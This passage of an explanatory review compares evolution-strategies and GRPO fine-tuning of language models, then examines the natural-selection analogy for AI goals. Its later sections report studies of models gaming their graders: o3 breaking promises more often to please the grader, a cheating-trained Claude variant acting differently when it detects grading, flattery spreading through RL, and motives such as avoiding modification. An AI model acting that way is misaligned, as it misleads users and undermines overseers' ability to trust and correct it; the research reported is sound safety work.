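With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.0005, this removes 0.5% of the accumulated movement at every step. A random walk then levels off at about the distance it would otherwise cover in 100 steps. In the other version the pull has a constant strength, so it returns small changes exactly to zero. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Change on Countdown (points) | Average change on six other tests (points) |
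|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, proportional pull | +43.8 | −1.0 |
| ES, 30 copies, constant pull | +44.3 | −0.9 |

Using 128 copies roughly halved the distance the weights moved, as the formula predicts, and almost eliminated the average loss. Anchoring achieved nearly the same with 30 copies and added only 1–2% to the running time, but it lowered the Countdown score by about a point.

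Even with 256 copies, the weights moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO, but the change in the model's output on the other tests had become about as small as GRPO's. The distance the weights move therefore does not alone determine how much a model forgets.

Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to call the loss of ability "drift" because it can reverse. In one run, the HellaSwag score fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps but recovered by the end. A random walk can restore an ability by chance, but not reliably. Over three runs with 30 copies, the final HellaSwag score was 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

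GRPO can also make a model forget. When the model was trained on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, GRPO rather than ES caused it to lose earlier abilities, mainly in school maths. Across all the models and tasks tried, the median change on other tests was −2.5 points for ES with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO.

### Over-fitting as a rival explanation

Ba and colleagues argue that large weight drift need not cause forgetting and that earlier studies had mostly observed overfitting to small training sets. They trained three models on GSM8K, with two passes through its thousands of problems. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

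Researchers tested which weight changes from fine-tuning mattered by undoing all the small ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 92% of the changed weights had moved by 0.0015 or less, and undoing changes of that size had little effect on accuracy at the trained task. The researchers conclude that most of the drift in the weights has no function.

Two things weaken this conclusion. Resetting 92% of the changes still left the model 64% as far from its starting point, because the remaining changes were the largest. A random walk would also produce few large changes. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00085 would put 76%, 92% and 98% of the changes below 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002, and Ba and colleagues measured 79%, 92% and 98%. The test also measured only the trained task, so it can't show whether the small changes affected other abilities.

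The largest changes may be more informative. Ba and colleagues found them mostly in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, and in its attention layers. Hoy and colleagues had found that the normalisation weights departed most from a random walk. ES may do much of its useful learning there.

The models kept their earlier abilities on five tests other than GSM8K. When each model gave a single answer per question, the average change under ES was between −0.5 and +1.5 points. But ES also did little to improve GSM8K scores, which changed by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points, compared with +7.8, +7.0 and +0.5 under GRPO. In the Countdown experiments, where ES caused forgetting, it had raised the score by 45 points.

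The amount of data may explain the disagreement, but this has not been established, because the compared studies also differed in their tasks and in how much the models learnt. Over-fitting does not explain Schweighofer and colleagues' results well. They used the same 200 examples throughout, yet the forgetting nearly disappeared with 128 copies, and the score on new Countdown puzzles rose. Training with ES on 200 examples of GSM8K or ProofWriter also caused no marked average loss.

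There is clearer evidence that the number of steps affects forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues cut the steps per task from 300 to 100 and changed nothing else, most of the forgetting on earlier tasks disappeared. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, much of the forgetting came after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. Both results fit the random-walk formula, in which the distance keeps growing with the number of steps, T, whether or not the model is still learning.

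Model size does not seem to explain much of the forgetting. Schweighofer and colleagues found no significant difference between models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Hoy and colleagues found worse forgetting in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-4B. Llama's Countdown score fell from 37% to 20% while it learnt the next three tasks, even at 100 steps each. But that was a single run, and the models come from different families.

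### Pass@K and the range of correct answers

The studies so far mostly judged a model by one answer per question. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and calculate

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@5 is 78%.

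A model can do well on Pass@1 and badly on Pass@32, or the reverse. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both 50%. Another model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its Pass@1 is 20% but its Pass@32 is 99.9%.

GRPO tends to push a model towards the first pattern. It makes answers that already succeed more likely, and rarer correct answers can disappear. ES does not reinforce particular answers directly, and Ba and colleagues give conditions under which the variety among its noisy copies should raise Pass@K in the updated model. They compared the two methods on the three models trained on GSM8K and on a fourth trained on harder maths. The scores are averages over six tests for the first three models and four maths tests for the last:

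| Model | Pass@1: before, GRPO, ES | Pass@32: before, GRPO, ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0, 42.9, 41.5 | 80.2, 79.9, 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1, 61.0, 59.6 | 83.0, 81.5, 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7, 52.9, 49.9 | 77.4, 78.0, 78.9 |

GRPO scored higher when models had one answer per problem (Pass@1), and evolution strategies (ES) scored higher when they had 32, though most of the differences were small. On the largest model, ES slightly lowered Pass@1.

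Some of these tests are poor measures of ability at K = 32. GPQA, a science test, has four options per question, so random guessing would score a Pass@32 of 99.99%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 21% of questions right with one answer each, which is below chance, and got at least one of 32 answers right on 94% of them. A higher Pass@32 on such a test may only mean that the model's guesses are more varied.

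Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, provide stronger evidence because they used maths problems whose answers are hard to guess. They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ES usually overtook RL at about K = 2, and its lead grew with K. Among the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the original model eventually overtook the one trained with RL but not the one trained with ES, up to the largest K they measured. For the largest models, they compared ES with published RL models trained by other teams, so differences in training may explain part of the gap there. This study also shares several authors with *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, but Ba and colleagues found the same pattern separately.

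Training with ES and then GRPO sometimes combined their strengths. On the harder maths, Ba and colleagues got a Pass@1 of 52.3% and a Pass@32 of 79.2% this way, with the same total training budget. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, the same order gave a lower Pass@32 than either method alone.

A wide range of answers is most useful when something can pick out the correct one, such as a program that checks proofs. Without a checker, the final answer can be chosen by majority vote. Ba and colleagues tried this with the model trained on harder maths, on four tests outside maths. With 16 or 32 votes, the ES model was more accurate on average than both the original and the GRPO model.

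## What evolution is taken to show about the goals of trained systems

Language models trained with evolution strategies sometimes lose abilities that the training score did not measure. Some writers on AI safety worry that training on a score similarly fails to determine a system's goals. Their main example is natural selection, which favoured those of our ancestors who reproduced most, yet few people try to leave as many descendants as possible.

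### The argument from natural selection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms by one measure, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including those it helps its relatives to pass on.
2. It produced humans, who pursue food, sex, status and much else for their own sake, and who sometimes act against fitness in new conditions, for example by using contraception.
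3. Training a neural network also picks out a system by its score, without fixing what the system pursues.
4. Therefore, training on a score need not produce a system that pursues the score.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it is not an optimiser, even though a person optimised its design. The training process is the "base optimiser", and the score it optimises is the "base objective". If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the network is a "mesa-optimiser" (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it uses in its search is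 its "mesa-objective".

In the analogy, natural selection is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Most organisms are not optimisers in this sense. A plant, for example, just follows heuristics that selection built into it.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how the two objectives can differ by imagining an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. As with the coin in CoinRun, training can't distinguish the intended objective (reach a door) from another one (reach something red). If the doors are then blue and the maze contains other red objects, an agent that pursues red things will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

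In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares draws a stronger conclusion. Soares expects some AI system to become good at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and predicts that its good behaviour will not carry over along with its abilities, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". Soares argues that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate thinking, because it helps with almost any task, but nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its developers want. Apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they didn't start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

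The single example of human evolution is enough to support the conclusion that a trained system need not pursue the score it was trained on, but it can't show how often training goes wrong. Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they rest their case on other arguments. The example also doesn't show that a trained system can't pursue its score, since at least one person probably understands genetic fitness and tries to maximise it.

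Soares's claim that alignment fails by default depends on AI training resembling natural selection in the relevant ways. Soares grants that humans can foresee problems and adjust their training methods, which natural selection could not do. A commenter under Soares's post adds that any successful method will exploit some difference between the two processes, so citing human evolution doesn't help to tell good proposals from bad ones.

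### How well humans did by evolution's measure

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputes the second premise. The fear behind the analogy is that an inner optimiser will take over and score very low on the outer process's objective. Cannell argues that humans score very high on evolution's objective if the measure is reproduction, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

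This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the human population kept growing on farms and in cities, which were very different from the conditions in which human brains evolved. If a robot controller had worked that well in conditions it hadn't evolved in, its designers would have said that it generalised.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* contrasts Cannell's claim with Soares's passage about condoms. The two disagree partly about what to measure, since Cannell counts the outcome and Soares considers what people are aiming at. The outcome so far doesn't show what people are aiming at. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs to the right does as well as one that seeks the coin, as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end.

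Reliable contraception has been widespread only since the 1960s, and birth rates in many countries have already fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. Humans' reproductive success may therefore decline further, or it may recover, because natural selection still favours people who have more children. Developers can count on a similar correction only if they can still retrain the system after it goes wrong.

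Another objection is that fitness was never a single fixed target, because what helps an organism reproduce depends on its surroundings and on other organisms. In training on labelled examples, by contrast, the right answers stay the same. Reinforcement learning (RL) is closer to natural selection in this respect, especially with several agents, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

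### Selecting a learner or selecting its behaviour

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. A genome builds a brain with certain drives and ways of learning rather than specifying an animal's actions, and the animal learns its behaviour during its life. When a generation dies, what it learnt is lost, and selection changes the genes only slightly. Human culture changed this by letting people pass on what they had learnt, so abilities could accumulate much faster than genes could change.

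Gradient descent edits the acting network directly and keeps the result of every step, so Pope thinks AI systems have no similar lost learning to start accumulating. To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out what the developer wants, give it vastly more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope expects gains from feeding the output of AI systems back into training, much as culture passes learning between human generations, but a smaller jump than culture produced.

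Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that fully explaining one development in human history is no reason to ignore evolution altogether. That standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The *Response* also contends that the mechanisms Pope expects in AI are the same ones that Pope says humans used to make their jump. Pope's history is also slightly oversimplified, because songbirds and chimpanzees pass on learnt behaviour too.

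The distinction that matters to Pope is between selecting learning rules and selecting weights. Evolutionary algorithms can do either, which makes them a useful check on it. Ackley and Littman evolved agents with inherited preferences, and Najarro and Risi evolved Hebbian learning rules. In both experiments, selection acted on a learner, and whatever an agent learnt was lost when its life ended. With pole balancers, fixed-weight walkers and language models fine-tuned by evolution strategies, the algorithm instead changed the weights that produced the behaviour. Gradient descent does the same, and selection with small mutations can follow the gradient on average.

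The analogy with humans is about the selection of learning rules. People kept learning under drives that selection had given them, and this learning took them into conditions where selection had never tested those drives. A network that stops learning after training has no such process, whether evolution or gradient descent set its weights. Pope's objection therefore weakens the case for a sudden jump in ability.

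It is a much weaker objection to the third premise, because a score can fail to determine a system's goal even when there is no inner learner. CMA-ES set the weights of Tang and colleagues' attention agent directly, and the agent still drove onto a fake lane drawn beside the real one.

Language models are hard to place in this dispute because their weights stay fixed while they work, but they adapt to what is in the conversation and to their own written reasoning, and RL trains them to do this well. Hubinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learnt their own optimisation algorithms. A model comes closer to the conditions Pope lists the more it learns while it works and the less anyone supervises it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomous or closely supervised AI systems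 will be, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

### Goal misgeneralisation without evolution

The red-door example from 2019 was a thought experiment, but two years later Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in trained agents. Besides CoinRun, they used a maze in which agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. The agents treated keys as valuable in themselves, much as humans treat food.

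These agents learnt by gradient-based RL, so the failure doesn't require a population or inherited learning rules. It doesn't require an agent either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to detect pneumonia that had learnt to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

Such experiments support the argument's conclusion better than human evolution does, because researchers can change the training and run it again. For example, moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the coin's fixed position caused it. The experiments do not show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. An agent could run past the coin out of habit, without searching through plans for one that reaches the end of the level.

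### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

By 2026, researchers were applying the mathematics of natural selection to RL. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* treats RL as a process that selects patterns inside a network by the behaviour they cause. If an agent earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens any pattern that led it to do so, whatever else that pattern might do in new conditions.

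Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) works through a small case exactly, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s)

T is the average level of the trait in the model's answers, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The full equation also has a term for offspring that differ from their parents, which is zero here because a given answer always has the same trait score. A trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward.

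Suppose that a model answers a question correctly half the time, and that training rewards only correctness:

| Invented answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Right, plain | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Right, flattering | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.39 |

The share of flattering answers rose from 30% to 39%, although flattery itself was not rewarded. It spread because only right answers contained it. If flattery had been as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones, at 60%, its share would not have changed.

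*Trait Hitchhiking* makes the same comparison by holding the rewards fixed and changing only which answers show the trait. The reward then follows the same course in every run even though the trait's course differs, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell the runs apart.

More varied training may also favour reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever it thinks will be rewarded. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and explores it in a toy model. An invented example shows how variety could help a strategy that works in many environments. Suppose that each of 1,000 training steps makes the strategies that succeed at that step 1% more likely relative to those that fail. With only one environment, a habit suited to it and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards both gain from every step, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the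 steps are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit gains from only 100 steps and becomes 2.7 times as likely. The general strategy gains from all 1,000 and becomes about 21,000 times as likely, so it can start out 1,000 times rarer than the habits and still overtake them.

This arithmetic overstates the chances of rare strategies, because RL can reinforce only what a model actually tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the resulting "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the model's state before RL strongly affects which traits come to dominate. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can still dominate from a lower starting probability if the training is varied enough, but each tenfold drop in that probability requires roughly ten times as much variety.

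### Language models that track the grader

Our ancestors could not aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. But language models learn about graders and rewards from ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins, so aiming at the score is a strategy that training can find and strengthen. Developers don't want models to aim at the score, because it only stands in for what they want the models to do.

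Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far models do this. A model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader behave alike whenever the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents in which the two conflicted. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this. They used training to convey this information because a capable model might treat it as false in a prompt or recognise a test.

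Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers repeated this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single RL run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
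| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more RL, o3's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learnt about the grader. The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the invented documents was between two other parties, its behaviour changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to such documents in general.

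Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The method also can't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses other motives that training might favour, including a desire to be deployed regardless of reward.

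Reward-seeking may be harder to train away than the mistake in CoinRun. Moving the coin fixed that mistake because running to the right then stopped earning reward. A model that works out what the grader rewards earns full reward in every environment, so Højmark and colleagues argue that adding new environments may not remove the strategy. Varied conditions stopped evolved robots from relying on quirks of their simulators, but every RL task has a grader, however much the tasks vary.

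Training can also produce a trait that appears only when a model detects that it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. Many of these rewarded cheating, and the model cheated on other graded tasks too. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told the model in a prompt that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.
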